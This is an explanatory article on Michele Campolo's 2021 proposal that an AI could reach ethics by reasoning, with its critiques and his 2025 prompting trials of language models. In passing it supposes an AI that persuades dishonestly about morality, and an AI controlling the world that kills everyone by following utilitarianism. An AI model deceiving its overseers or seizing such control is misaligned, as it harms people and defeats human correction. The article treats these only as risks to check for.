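# Michele Campolo's proposal "From language to ethics by automated reasoning"

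## What Campolo proposed in 2021

*From language to ethics by automated reasoning* (2021), by Michele Campolo, is a short essay on AI alignment, the problem of making an artificial intelligence act well. Campolo conjectured that an AI with enough knowledge of the world, expressed in ordinary language, could become aligned just by reasoning, without anyone first giving it human values. He posted the essay on 21 November 2021 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people who study the risks of AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

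Campolo has a bachelor's degree in mathematics. He did research for four years at CEEALAR, a charity in Blackpool, England, and now works independently. CEEALAR gives free or subsidised board and lodging to people who study or work on projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

To explain his motive, Campolo asks readers to imagine that AI technology exists in the year 1500. They want a machine that will condemn witch hunts and give persuasive reasons for doing so, although many people around them approve of the hunts. A machine that took its values from those people would presumably approve too. Campolo wants one that could recognize moral mistakes that the people around it miss, whether in 1500 or today.

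The AI in Campolo's proposal thinks in natural language, the language people speak and write, and nobody gives it a list of moral rules to apply. The nearest thing to it in 2021 was a language model, an AI that developers train to predict text and that can then answer questions and reason in words. Campolo calls this "automated reasoning" in his title, but in computer science the term usually refers to a field in which programs derive conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules of logic. Some researchers approach machine ethics that way, translating social, legal or ethical rules into a formal language so that a program can check them.

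In the 2021 essay, Campolo uses "aligned" to describe an AI that does good. Many researchers instead call an AI aligned when it does what its makers or users want. By Campolo's definition, a machine that faithfully served an oppressive government would not be aligned. On *Ongoing project on moral AI*, the page where he collects his posts on the subject, he drops the word and says that "moral" is a better target than "safe" or "aligned".

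### An agent that works out its own preferences

The November essay continues Campolo's "Naturalism and AI alignment", published in April 2021. Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true independently of anyone's opinion. Ethical naturalism is the form of moral realism that holds that moral facts are facts about the natural world, and that an observer could therefore learn that pain is bad in roughly the way scientists learn other facts. Oesterheld (2018) had already argued, in *Moral realism and AI alignment*, that even people who reject moral realism should want realists to try alignment methods based on it, because trying them would avoid the philosophical dispute and help resolve the non-philosophical disagreements.

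Campolo described two machines in April. One, which he called Scientist AI, is an artificial researcher that applies the scientific method to build accurate models of the world. Its designers could leave out emotions and the usual human biases. Its purpose is to test naturalism. After it has learned for a while, people search its knowledge base. Naturalism gains support if they find statements comparable to "pain is bad", and loses credibility if they find nothing moral, or at most a summary of what humans happen to prefer. Campolo saw a practical problem with this test, since the knowledge might be stored as a huge collection of numbers that nobody can read.

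To solve this problem, Campolo proposed an agent that acts on what it learns. This agent, which he did not name, also begins with a drive to gather knowledge, but it can hold several conflicting goals, give itself new ones and treat its own preferences as an unsolved problem. Campolo compared it to a person, who starts life with innate drives and later does what he or she believes to be important. He claimed that, if naturalism is correct, there is an agent of this kind that learns moral facts from the physical world and behaves accordingly. When a reader pressed him, he stressed that he was claiming only that one such agent is possible, and that he guaranteed nothing about all agents of this kind. He said the hard part is defining "act according to what you believe is important" in formal terms without building in any particular values.

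The November essay is about this second agent, which Campolo describes as deriving its preferences, "a partial order over world-histories", from its knowledge of the natural world. A world-history is a whole course of events, not only the final state. A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

Suppose the agent starts out with a single preference, for more knowledge when all else is equal, and compares three histories. In A, it learns a great deal of chemistry. B is the same except that the agent learns less. In C, it learns even more than in A, but its experiments poison a river. The agent ranks A above B because they differ only in how much it learns. It has no ranking of C against A or B, because C also differs from them in the harm to the river.

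Having no ranking between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the agent judged A and C equally good, it would have to rank C above B, because it ranks A above B. A missing ranking has no such implication, and the agent can fill it in later. If it learns what the poison does to people downstream and concludes that B is better than C, it must also rank A above C to be consistent.

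A utility function is a formula that gives every outcome a number for the machine to maximise, so a designer who writes one ranks all outcomes before the machine has learned anything. Campolo instead leaves most of the ranking blank and expects knowledge and reasoning to complete it. The November argument has to make it plausible that they would complete it in a good way.

### From human altruism to the conjecture

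Some humans act and think ethically. Campolo reasoned that if researchers understood the causes of this behaviour and reproduced them in an AI, the AI would be roughly aligned, and that the alignment should be more robust if they also removed some human cognitive biases.

He listed six factors that may lie behind ethical behaviour:

- First-person experience, meaning pleasure and pain. Philosophers call the felt quality of experience "qualia". Humans who felt nothing would struggle to survive, Campolo thought, let alone to consider what others feel.
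- Theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. Without it a person probably could not reason about what is good or bad for someone else.
- Empathy. People feel better or worse depending on what somebody else is feeling, which gives them an incentive to reduce harm.
- Social and cultural drives. Culture influences which actions people perceive as good, and they adjust their behaviour because they want others to think well of them.
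- Game-theoretical reasoning. A person can cooperate without caring about anyone else, simply because cooperation pays best.
- Moral reasoning, in which people classify actions as good or bad by a system of beliefs that they hold to be true. Campolo's examples are religious believers who rely on dogmas, and philosophers who ask what matters most given what they know about the world. Some of those philosophers, he adds, act on the answer.

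The list explains how people can be good better than it explains why some of them are. Nearly everyone has all six factors in some measure, including people who behave very badly. This is consistent with Campolo's claim that if we could replicate every factor in artificial minds, "at least some of these minds would end up thinking ethically". That claim is weaker than his initial premise that copying the causes gives a roughly aligned AI. A developer who relied on the weaker claim would still have to find out which minds had turned out well.

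Nobody knew how to build an AI with all six factors, so Campolo asked which of them a designer could leave out. He thought that if morality is at least partly objective, an AI that recognised the relevant features of the world would probably understand ethics without some of the other factors. He went on to conjecture that an AI "can become aligned just by reasoning", provided it has enough knowledge of the world in natural language. On this view, reasoning about truth extends to moral truth, and an AI can act ethically without qualia, empathy or social drives.

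That list of things the AI can do without does not include theory of mind or game-theoretical reasoning, and Campolo does not explain why. He most likely assumed that theory of mind comes with the knowledge, since a system that understands the world as well as a human does must understand that people have thoughts and feelings. But when he considers what would follow if the conjecture failed, he includes "a functional equivalent of empathy and theory of mind" among the ingredients that a mind might then need in addition to reasoning. This leaves it somewhat unclear exactly which factors belong in the minimal set he was looking for.

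Campolo's conjecture is about an AI that is aligned and *acts* ethically, but the sentence leading up to it is about an AI that will probably *understand* ethics. He doesn't argue that understanding ethics leads to acting ethically, and instead builds that connection into the AI's design.

### What goes in and what should come out

In April the agent was to learn about the world by studying it, like a scientist. In November Campolo proposed starting instead with an AI that takes in and produces natural language and already understands the world at a human level. No such system existed at the time. Campolo conceded that one might never exist, since some people held that human-level intelligence requires subjective experience, but language models kept improving and he saw no strong reason for the progress to stop.

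The formal model of the agent would then convert this system into an AI that decides how to act by asking itself whether anything in the world is valuable, as some people do in their lives, and acting on its answer. The essay gives little more detail about the mechanism. Campolo had been somewhat more concrete a few months earlier, when he suggested in a reply to a reader of the April essay that the job might need several agents working together: one keeps expanding a store of knowledge, another searches the store for anything of value, and a third decides what to do based on what the others have found. The system would need control only over what it writes in a text window, not power over the world.

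In the same reply, Campolo imagined how the AI might reason. It knows many facts and does not believe in divine commands or in rules built into reality. It knows that some things have conscious experiences, and this seems to it valuable in itself. It sees no other source of value for the moment, so it decides to act on this one. Campolo gave such an outcome a "non-trivial chance", which is much more cautious than the conjecture sounds when read alone.

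The result should be an AI that reasons about ethics and can research how to do the most good, in the style of effective altruism. Campolo held that the conversion requires no utility function encoding human values. Designers would therefore not have to merge human preferences without bias or decide how much weight to give other sentient creatures, two problems Campolo had pointed out in April. An AI that learns about the world from human writing will still encounter human values throughout it, but Campolo ruled out having a designer pick some of them and install them as the AI's goal.

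He limited his claim to an "independent-ethical-thinking module", as opposed to a safety module that would make a language model safe once attached. If the resulting AI makes a statement about morality, people will still have to examine the code to work out what it means by "morality" and whether it is communicating honestly or trying to persuade them. For the same reason, he regarded repeated tests on AIs of varied design as practically mandatory.

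This limit makes the proposal more defensible but less useful. An AI whose every moral statement needs checking is worth hearing, but should not yet be put in charge. The checking is also harder than "look at the code" suggests. A language model's code is short and shows almost nothing about what the model has learned, which is stored in the numbers that training produces. Campolo had noticed this problem with Scientist AI in April, and it also applies to his own proposal if the starting material is a language model.

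### What the essay left undone

When Campolo published the proposal, it still lacked its central piece, a formal (mathematical or algorithmic) model of the agent. He said that he was working on the model and that it would help to test the conjecture around the time AI reached human level in understanding natural language. He asked readers who knew that field to get in touch. He did not publish a first toy model until December 2023, in a post called "Free agents". Before then, nobody could test the conjecture because nobody had specified the agent.

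The essay drew little attention. On LessWrong it has 4 karma (the running tally of readers' votes) and four comments. One comment, by Vladimir Nesov, only tells somebody to stop posting the same comment twice, and another is a reply by Campolo. The other two, by Jon Garcia, contain all the substantive criticism. Garcia doubted that an AI could get real understanding from words alone, and that understanding would be enough to make it aligned. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Campolo's list of posts shows 8 points and no comments for the essay. By comparison, his April essay had drawn 12 comments on LessWrong, and a later one, "Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment", reached 45 points on the Effective Altruism Forum.

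## Whether reasoning alone could reach moral truth

An AI can reach moral truth by reasoning only if moral truth exists. Campolo set out two views of what makes moral statements true. If opinions, feelings or attitudes make them true, people reach their moral conclusions because they are human, and a rational mind with other feelings or another cultural background should reach different ones. On this view, objective moral knowledge and progress are illusions. If morality depends instead on features of the world that hold whatever anyone thinks, different rational minds should reach similar conclusions. Campolo expected some overlap but not full agreement, because culture also influences what people believe about right and wrong.

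The conjecture depends on morality being at least partly objective. If morality is subjective, an AI without feelings could still learn what humans approve of, but reasoning would give it no grounds for sharing their approval.

### Moral facts that an AI could discover

For the proposal to work, moral facts must be objective, and the AI must be able to find them with the reasoning it uses for ordinary facts. A philosopher can accept that moral facts exist but deny that the AI could find them this way. Non-naturalists believe in moral facts but do not consider them facts about the natural world. In a reply collected in *All of Michele Campolo's Comments + Replies*, Campolo quotes another writer's remark that a view of this kind makes "no empirical predictions", for instance about how far rational agents will converge. A non-naturalist could agree that pain is objectively bad and still expect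 that a machine would never discover this, even if it studied all of nature.

Campolo's naturalism includes both assumptions, that there are moral facts and that people can learn them by studying nature. He did not claim in his April essay to have proved it, and he later added a note suggesting that readers "allergic" to realism think instead of ideal observer theory, on which the right thing to do is what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Morality can then depend on attitudes, but the AI still has to acquire the right ones by learning facts. That may not be enough, because an observer that knew everything but had no feelings might not approve of anything.

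One reader of the April essay asked Campolo to spell out his naturalism and explain why philosophical reasoning about morality should lead to truth. The reader suspected that "morality" refers ambiguously to people's own goals, the rules they invent to get along, and strategies such as fairness and retribution that are useful to almost any agent who has to live among others.

Campolo connected truth with success at tasks. An AI relies on a model of the world to carry out its tasks. If changing a belief in that model makes the AI fail at a task, the new belief is false for that task. An agent with many different tasks needs beliefs that work for all of them, and Campolo was content to call such beliefs true. He expected general agents to learn about electromagnetism, for example, because light is present almost everywhere. He also expected some of them to learn that certain brain states go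 with pleasant experiences, and that rocks have nothing like those states.

This explains how an agent could reach truths much better than it explains why any of them would be moral. An agent that mistakes an unpleasant brain state for a pleasant one will make bad predictions about what people say and do, and it can learn from those failures. But an agent that knows everything about pain except that pain is bad will predict just as well as one that knows this too, and it will fail at nothing unless somebody has already given it the task of preventing pain. Another reader made the related objection that a human can deny that anything is valuable in itself, so an AI can too, and that Campolo had assumed the contrary without arguing for it. The same reader pointed out that science might discover that value is subjective, or that ethical systems merely evolved, which would also be knowledge gained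 by studying nature.

### What agreement between minds would show

Campolo hoped that experiments would settle whether reasoning alone could reach moral truth. If many AIs with different designs and different starting knowledge reached the same moral conclusions, he would be more confident that they had found something objective. Agreement is good evidence of truth when the parties reached it independently and had no other reason to agree.

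Humans do agree to some extent. In his later post *Free agents*, Campolo observed that many people who ask what matters conclude that conscious experience has value, and he doubted that any ethicist had ever recommended the greatest possible suffering for everyone. He attributed this agreement partly to shared principles of reasoning and partly to shared evolved biases, such as empathy. Only the shared reasoning supports the conjecture, because his AI is supposed to work without empathy.

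A commenter on that post objected that people learn morality from one another, so their agreement could be due to the spread of one culture. The world has also converged on Coca-Cola, Taylor Swift and jeans. The commenter contrasted this with the legend of the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, in which seventy scholars work in isolation. Campolo replied that he had not meant to exclude social interaction, and that he offered the historical record as information to take into account. That is reasonable, but it does not make people's moral views independent of one another.

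AIs that learn from human writing do not provide independent evidence of moral truth either. In the comments on Campolo's November essay, Jon Garcia imagined a language model that keeps generating moral statements, works out what they imply in hypothetical situations, looks for conflicts, and retrains itself on the statements that conflict least. Garcia expected this process to converge because human moralities already form "a relatively tight cluster". Several models trained this way could therefore agree because they started from similar human moralities, whether or not those moralities are true.

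Campolo's answer to this kind of worry was to vary the environments and the starting biases as well. Another commenter on *Free agents* thought that humanity had already run that experiment on itself. The Golden Rule comes up often, but moral views vary widely and people go to war over minor differences. Campolo suggested that some basic statements might be true in every culture, such as that reducing pain for everyone is better than maximising it, while answers to other questions depend on culture. If so, reasoning might establish only a few basic moral claims. It would condemn universal torture, but it might not settle whether the witch hunts were wrong, since their supporters also believed they were preventing harm.

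### Evolution as a rival explanation

Evolution may explain moral agreement without any appeal to moral truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce evolutionary debunking arguments with an example. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has any justification for it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped our values to a significant extent, and it favors values that lead to reproductive success, whether or not they are correct. On this argument, our values are therefore unjustified, even if some of them happen to be right.

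Some of these arguments target only particular values. Dale and Saad cite philosophers who argue that evolution discredits egoism but not impartial benevolence, and another who uses the argument against people's preference for their own species. Campolo could welcome such results, since he wanted an AI with fewer human biases. An argument against all moral values at once would be a much bigger problem for his proposal, because it would leave the AI nothing to correct its values with. Dale and Saad consider these global arguments arguably the least plausible kind, because when an argument would overturn a very large share of what people believe, it may be more sensible to reject the argument.

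A mind that learns from human text still has this problem. Even if its designers leave out empathy, the text is full of moral judgements by people who had empathy, tribal loyalties and a fear of death. Campolo came close to conceding this in the discussion of *Free agents*. He wanted an agent in a more objective position than a human philosopher, but said that an agent without direct access to moral truth might have to rely on human intuitions because they were the most reliable ones available.

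The text also contains the debunking arguments. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could remove the premises from large datasets, where they are scattered and repeated in many forms. Training an AI to imitate human responses to the arguments is difficult because the experts disagree. And an AI that takes such arguments seriously may apply them to itself, since it will know that imperfectly rational humans helped choose its initial values. Good reasoning could therefore make Campolo's AI less confident in the morality it had read about.

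### The dispute over moral progress

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that debunkers cannot explain why human values have become more liberal over time, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. He uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, promotes respect for the individual's dignity, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Campolo cited this paper in *Free agents* when he wrote that moral progress is "far from being a random walk" (a path on which every step goes in a random direction).

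A commenter there did not find Huemer convincing. Campolo answered that if history had shown growing oppression and violence, people might have acknowledged the trend without calling it progress. The commenter replied that people in such a world would congratulate themselves on their ever deeper loyalty to family, race or country instead of calling it "oppression", just as the leaders of honour killings presumably see themselves as defenders of morality. Campolo pointed out that few ethicists today cite the decline of patriotism as a reason to deny moral progress, and that some trends, such as rising steel production, could not plausibly count as improvements in values. But today's ethicists grew up at the end of the trend they are judging, so their approval is weak evidence.

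*"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, takes up a blunter form of the same objection, that later generations will judge us harshly, as we judge earlier ones, and that all of it is "just random changes". Random change could look like progress. Suppose a society's views on many questions drift in small, independent, random steps. The expected squared distance between its views in a past year and its views today is then proportional to the number of years in between. People looking back would tend to find each century closer to their own values than the one before, and would call this progress.

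Huemer argues that different cultures have moved in the same direction. This counts against purely random drift, because societies that drift independently should on average move further apart. The cause of the shared movement remains open, but one candidate is wealth. A commenter on *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that wealth produces liberal values in much the way it produces roads and televisions. Huemer had considered a gene that makes people illiberal in poor societies and liberal in prosperous ones, and saw no clear reason for it. But wealth could promote liberal values without such a gene, since liberal rules serve many people's self-interest and prosperous societies are better at suppressing violence.

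Even if reasoning drove the trend, feeling may also have been necessary. A commenter on *Free agents* asked whether a society made up entirely of high-functioning sociopaths would also progress towards liberalism, and leaned strongly towards no. The question is very close to the conjecture because such a society would have intelligence without empathy. Campolo did not discuss the example. He said only that he expected some convergence among agents with different starting values, but did not know how much.

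### If the AI concludes that nothing matters

Nihilism is the view that nothing is valuable or more worth doing than anything else. Campolo called it the "default failure mode" of his approach, because the AI could ask whether anything in the world is valuable and answer no. If many AIs of varied design and initial knowledge gave this answer, he would accept that morality is subjective and centred on humans. In that case, a mind would need some of the other factors on his list, as well as reasoning, to develop a concept of morality.

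Unanimous nihilism among the AIs would count against the conjecture, but Campolo concludes more from it than it would justify. It would suggest either that there are no moral facts or that these AIs could not discover them. For example, pain might be objectively bad, but a mind that had never felt pain might be unable to recognise this. The AIs might also agree because they had all read the same sceptical philosophers.

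An AI could make a more dangerous mistake than accepting nihilism. The reader who asked Campolo to spell out his naturalism feared that an AI would confidently adopt a bad moral theory, such as classical utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total happiness. The reader thought that an AI in control of the whole world that really followed this theory would kill everyone or do something similarly bad.

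### Betting against nihilism

An AI that found nihilism very convincing might still not act on it. Campolo appealed to moral uncertainty, in which someone has to act while holding several moral views with different degrees of belief. He thought that an AI with some remaining belief in the value of conscious experience might let that belief guide its actions.

Campolo gave no figures, so the following ones are invented for illustration. An AI has 90% belief in nihilism and 10% in the view that suffering is bad. It can relieve somebody's suffering, which is worth +10 if suffering is bad and 0 if nihilism is true. The expected value is the average of the two, weighted by belief:

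0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = +1

Doing nothing is worth 0 on both views, so the AI should help. Nihilism always adds zero to the sum, so it cannot change which option has the higher value, however strongly the AI believes it.

The result depends on the rule for combining views. Under a rival rule called My Favorite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014, an agent follows the theory it finds most credible. The AI finds nihilism most credible, and nihilism gives it no reason either to help or to walk past. Dale and Saad object that this rule does not account for how much is at stake and that it conflicts with plausible forms of dominance reasoning. Dominance reasoning says that one should choose an option that is at least as good on every view and better on some, as helping is here. They note that philosophers often regard the expected-value approach as the default, though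 it requires a common scale for values from different theories, and there is no agreed way to construct one.

The bet is also fragile in another way. Suppose the AI moves 10% of its belief from nihilism to an opposite view, on which relieving suffering is bad and worth −10:

0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0

The AI is now indifferent, although it is less nihilistic than before. If it believed the kind view at 11% and the cruel one at 9%, the total would be +0.2 and it would help again. So under this bet, nihilism doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the balance between the remaining views. The AI has to work out that balance by reasoning, and if it has found no evidence for any moral view, it has no obvious reason to favour the kind one.

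Philosophers disagree about whether the bet works even when no opposite view is considered. Jacob Ross argued in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) that an agent may set nihilism aside when deciding what to do, even if it finds nihilism probable. William MacAskill disputed this in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013). The bet assigns every option a value of zero under nihilism, which treats nihilism as the claim that all options are equally good. A nihilist may say instead that options have no value to compare, which resembles the missing rankings in Campolo's model of preferences. The first term of the sum is then undefined, and so is the total, even if the AI gives nihilism a probability of only 1%.

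Campolo acknowledged that the outcome depends on how the AI combines its moral views, and that this is hard to predict. The rule for combining them is itself a claim about how one ought to act. Either the AI would have to discover that rule by reasoning too, or its designers would have to choose it and so settle part of the ethics in advance.

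## What language models say when asked what matters

An AI passes Campolo's 2021 test if it asks itself whether anything is valuable and concludes that consciousness has some value and that reducing suffering is better than maximising it. Hardly anyone has argued that more suffering is better, so an AI that merely imitated human writing would very likely pass, as would one that had worked out moral truth for itself. The test can therefore detect a nihilistic AI, but it is much worse at distinguishing moral reasoning from imitation. It also requires an AI that understands the world at a human level from language alone, and Jon Garcia doubted that anyone could build one.

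### Learning about the world from words

Garcia's doubt came from the symbol grounding problem, which is how words come to refer to things in the world and not only to other words. In the comments under Campolo's essay, he argued that people build their mental maps of the world through perception, which gives them huge amounts of information. Language conveys much less information, and people use it to copy part of their map into someone else's head. A word means something to the listener because it connects to something already on the listener's map. An AI that had only encountered words would have no such map, so Garcia thought it might need a real or simulated body. He left open the possibility that the AI could instead form an equally detailed map from text if it took in vastly more language than a child does.

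Campolo replied that language could serve as the external environment. An AI would learn from patterns in text much as a child learns from patterns in what it sees and touches. He agreed with Garcia that nobody could be sure this would produce a good understanding of the world.

Developers have since tried the route that Garcia left open. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also cite a study in which people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than a New York Times advice column. But Rezaei and colleagues (2025), cited in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), found that skill with moral language does not carry over to understanding norms in physical and social settings. Some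 developers no longer rely on text alone. Google's Gemini models, for example, also process images, so a test on them cannot show what an AI could learn from words alone.

### Garcia's self-consistency loop

In his second comment, Garcia supposed that Campolo's AI would be a language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Such a model would mostly reword its training text when writing about morality. The people who wrote that text disagree with one another, so he expected the model to contradict itself. He hoped its developers had at least trained it on more of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy than of Reddit.

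He then suggested the self-consistency loop described earlier, in which the model looks for conflicts between its moral statements, writes new statements that reduce the conflict, and retrains on those. Garcia thought this might supply the "coherent" part of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where their wishes would agree.

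The loop can find a conflict without showing how to resolve it. Suppose the model's statements include "one must never lie" and "one must always protect an innocent person from a murderer." These conflict when a murderer asks where the victim is hiding. Permitting lies that save lives would restore consistency, and so would requiring honesty even when someone dies as a result. Most people would prefer the first solution.

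An experiment at Google DeepMind resembles Garcia's loop in that a model learns from its own judgements of moral writing. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that a person could not both fulfil. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded it for writing arguments that won these comparisons.

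The training made the model's verdicts more consistent. Swapping the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its moral judgement did not improve. When the model read both sides of an everyday conflict, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also cut the untrained model's rate of changed verdicts to 2.1% by showing it four worked examples.

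The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a model that becomes more consistent also becomes better at ethics. It doesn't directly test Garcia's idea, because it rewarded good arguments and never searched for conflicts between principles.

### Campolo's trials on existing models

Campolo never built the agent his 2021 test called for. Instead, he asked existing language models what matters, mostly between August and December 2025. He published the results on 27 April 2026 under a title he admitted was provocative, "Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you". The results, which he calls preliminary, consist of about 20 to 30 prompts with the models' answers.

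Campolo used five main models. Three were commercial products: xAI's Grok 4 Expert, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Thinking and Perplexity's Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth was Olmo 3 32B Think, from the Allen Institute for AI. For comparison, he added Dolphin, a version of a Mistral model that answers requests most other models refuse.

Most of Campolo's prompts began with a long instruction to act as a very intelligent, rational and unbiased philosopher who reasons from first principles, keeps asking whether it is wrong, and ignores what other people believe unless they are correct. One of three tasks followed. Some prompts asked whether some things matter more than others and are worth acting on. Others asked for the best argument for nihilism or moral relativism, the best argument that some things matter, and a verdict between them. The rest asked a multiple-choice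 question about what matters most, with four options: a universal rule, reducing suffering and perhaps improving wellbeing, acting virtuously, or nothing.

Campolo reports five findings:

1. When his prompts ask for unbiased reasoning, the models tend to answer that some things do matter.
2. They tend to base this answer on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness, including when they have just argued for the opposite view. The order of the two arguments does not seem to be the main cause.
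3. They may give similar answers to prompts that do not ask for careful reasoning, such as one that only asks the model to answer as an observer of the universe.
4. They tend to answer differently when the prompt is short. To "Does anything matter? If yes, what matters? If no, say why", Grok replied that objectively nothing does, and that things matter only because people decide they do. Perplexity surveyed nihilism, existentialism and other philosophies and concluded that people can create meaning.
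5. They argue for nihilism at length if somebody asks them to.

The one exception was an answer from Olmo, which chose "nothing matters" when given the multiple-choice question and the persona of an unbiased observer. It argued that suffering is real and that conscious beings avoid it, but that calling it bad is a further judgement that does not follow from those facts. Campolo suspected that Olmo might reason less well than the other models, and in another conversation it did answer that flourishing and less suffering matter. But its argument is a standard one in philosophy, and anyone defending the conjecture needs to answer it.

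Campolo thought the trial with Gemini was the most important. He asked Gemini to write a prompt that would draw unbiased moral reasoning from a language model, then gave Gemini that prompt in a new conversation. The prompt told the model to doubt radically and take nihilism seriously, and allowed it to fall back on a wager if it could not establish the truth. Gemini used the wager, rejecting nihilism as useless without claiming to have shown that it is false. This is close to the bet against nihilism that Campolo had described in 2021.

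Campolo found it very interesting that the model used this argument. Gemini's answer is mixed evidence for the conjecture. Gemini wrote that pain by its nature commands one to stop it, which is close to Campolo's naturalism, but also that moral facts independent of minds are "highly improbable". In addition, the prompt had suggested the wager. Before the trial, when Gemini explained how the prompt would work, it gave minimising suffering as a made-up example of a conclusion. Campolo noticed this and thought the model either was already biased or had already done the reasoning.

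In further conversations, Campolo told Gemini to adopt its conclusion as its "Prime Directive" and asked for advice. Gemini recommended a plant-based diet, donations to effective charities and a United Nations office to reduce the risk of human extinction. Campolo observed that by this point Gemini was drawing on effective altruism and no longer reasoning from first principles.

### Why the models might give these answers

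The most obvious explanation is post-training, the training after the text-prediction stage that gives a model its manner, reasoning habits and safety behaviour. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and saying that suffering matters sounds nicer than saying that nothing does. Campolo doubted that this was the main cause, because post-training of this kind did not stop the models from defending nihilism or giving bleak answers to the short question, and Dolphin, with its different post-training, mostly agreed with the other models. These points are weaker than he suggested. A helpful assistant will argue for nihilism on request, and removing a model's refusals need not remove everything else it has learned about how an assistant talks. Campolo accepted that ruling out this explanation would require tests on base models, which have had no post-training, but he did not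 run such tests.

The prompts may also have produced the answers. Asking for a rational and evidence-based reply could push a model towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, or towards the style of effective altruists. Campolo replied that "rational" could just as well suggest Kant, who based ethics on universal rules, and that models gave similar answers to the observer prompt, which contained no request for rationality. But that prompt still included the question of what is worth doing something about, which invites a list of problems to solve, and suffering is an obvious one. In the multiple-choice question, most models chose the only option that mentioned suffering or wellbeing.

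Campolo took more seriously the idea that the models give the view of the average ethicist, since nearly every moral theory gives some importance to suffering and wellbeing. He ranked this explanation second, perhaps in combination with some bias from the prompts. He objected that Aristotle and Kant, probably the most discussed moral philosophers, were not consequentialists, and that Perplexity and Grok gave more space to justice, virtue and knowledge when he asked them to answer as an average philosopher. He acknowledged that if this explanation is right, the method has a serious limit, because these prompts could not reveal what people will come to think important in a few decades. For example, a model trained on the writings of 1500 would give the average view of witch hunts at that time.

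Campolo rejected the simpler idea that the models repeat whatever their training text most often says about what matters. If they did, he argued, the long prompts should have drawn the same existentialist answers as the short one. But the prompts also differ in subject. "Does anything matter?" sounds like a question about the meaning of life, while the longer prompts ask about priorities or moral theories, so a model could repeat different parts of its training text in reply to each.

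Campolo could not dismiss two other explanations because they were so general. Current models may not be capable enough to recognise that their answer is wrong, or human text may contain a bias that no model can overcome. As an example of the second, he said that if developers changed the training text to describe unicorns as ordinary animals, a language model would believe it, whereas deceiving a robot that could see and touch would require putting horns on real horses. He objected that neither explains why the models picked suffering instead of, say, honour.

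Campolo prefers the explanation that the models reason about how the world works. They learn from their training text that rocks are probably not conscious, that some animals are, and that some conscious beings feel pleasure and pain. They then infer that such a being is generally better off healthy and happy than in severe pain, and that a world full of healthy and happy beings is better than one where the same beings suffer. He added that the models may never go through these steps explicitly and may have something more like an intuition.

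The first steps are factual, and a language model could learn them from text. The word "better" appears only in the last two. A model might have inferred that judgement from the facts, as Campolo thinks, or picked it up from the many sentences written by people who dislike pain. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training a model on text that describes brains, bodies and behaviour but contains no ethics. Nobody has tested such a model, and removing every moral judgement from a large body of human writing would be extremely difficult.

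### What the agreement is worth

Campolo considered the answers to be evidence that people can learn what matters by reasoning about the world, but found it hard to judge how strong that evidence was. A calculation with invented numbers suggests that it is weak. Suppose a model that reasons its way to moral truth has a 0.95 probability of answering that suffering matters, and a model that repeats its sources has a 0.90 probability. One such answer favours reasoning over repetition by

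0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 to 1

and ten independent answers favour it by

(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 to 1

Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now give reasoning a probability of about 63%. An answer that nothing matters has a probability of 0.05 under the first explanation and 0.10 under the second, so it halves the odds of reasoning. On these figures, a single answer like Olmo's would more than cancel the effect of the other ten.

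The ten answers are not independent either. Neuman and colleagues gave ethical dilemmas to seven leading models and found that the models generally reached the same decisions. They assumed that all seven had learned from basically the same web text, so any differences would probably come from post-training. If shared text guarantees that ten models answer alike, their ten answers are no stronger evidence than one. Campolo's 2021 test required AIs with different initial knowledge, but the models he used in 2025 probably differed little in this respect.

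### How stable the models' judgements are

Campolo tried most of his prompts only once or twice on any one model, so he could not tell how much an answer depended on the wording or on chance. He gave Dolphin the arguments for nihilism and for value in both orders. When the arguments for value came first, Dolphin's conclusion was based on the undeniable reality of pleasure and pain. Its conclusion when the arguments for nihilism came first was that values may not be objectively true but are practically necessary. He could not say whether the order or randomness caused the difference.

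Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied this kind of instability in everyday moral questions on a much larger scale, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They then altered the posts while keeping the conflict the same, and gathered 129,156 judgements from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

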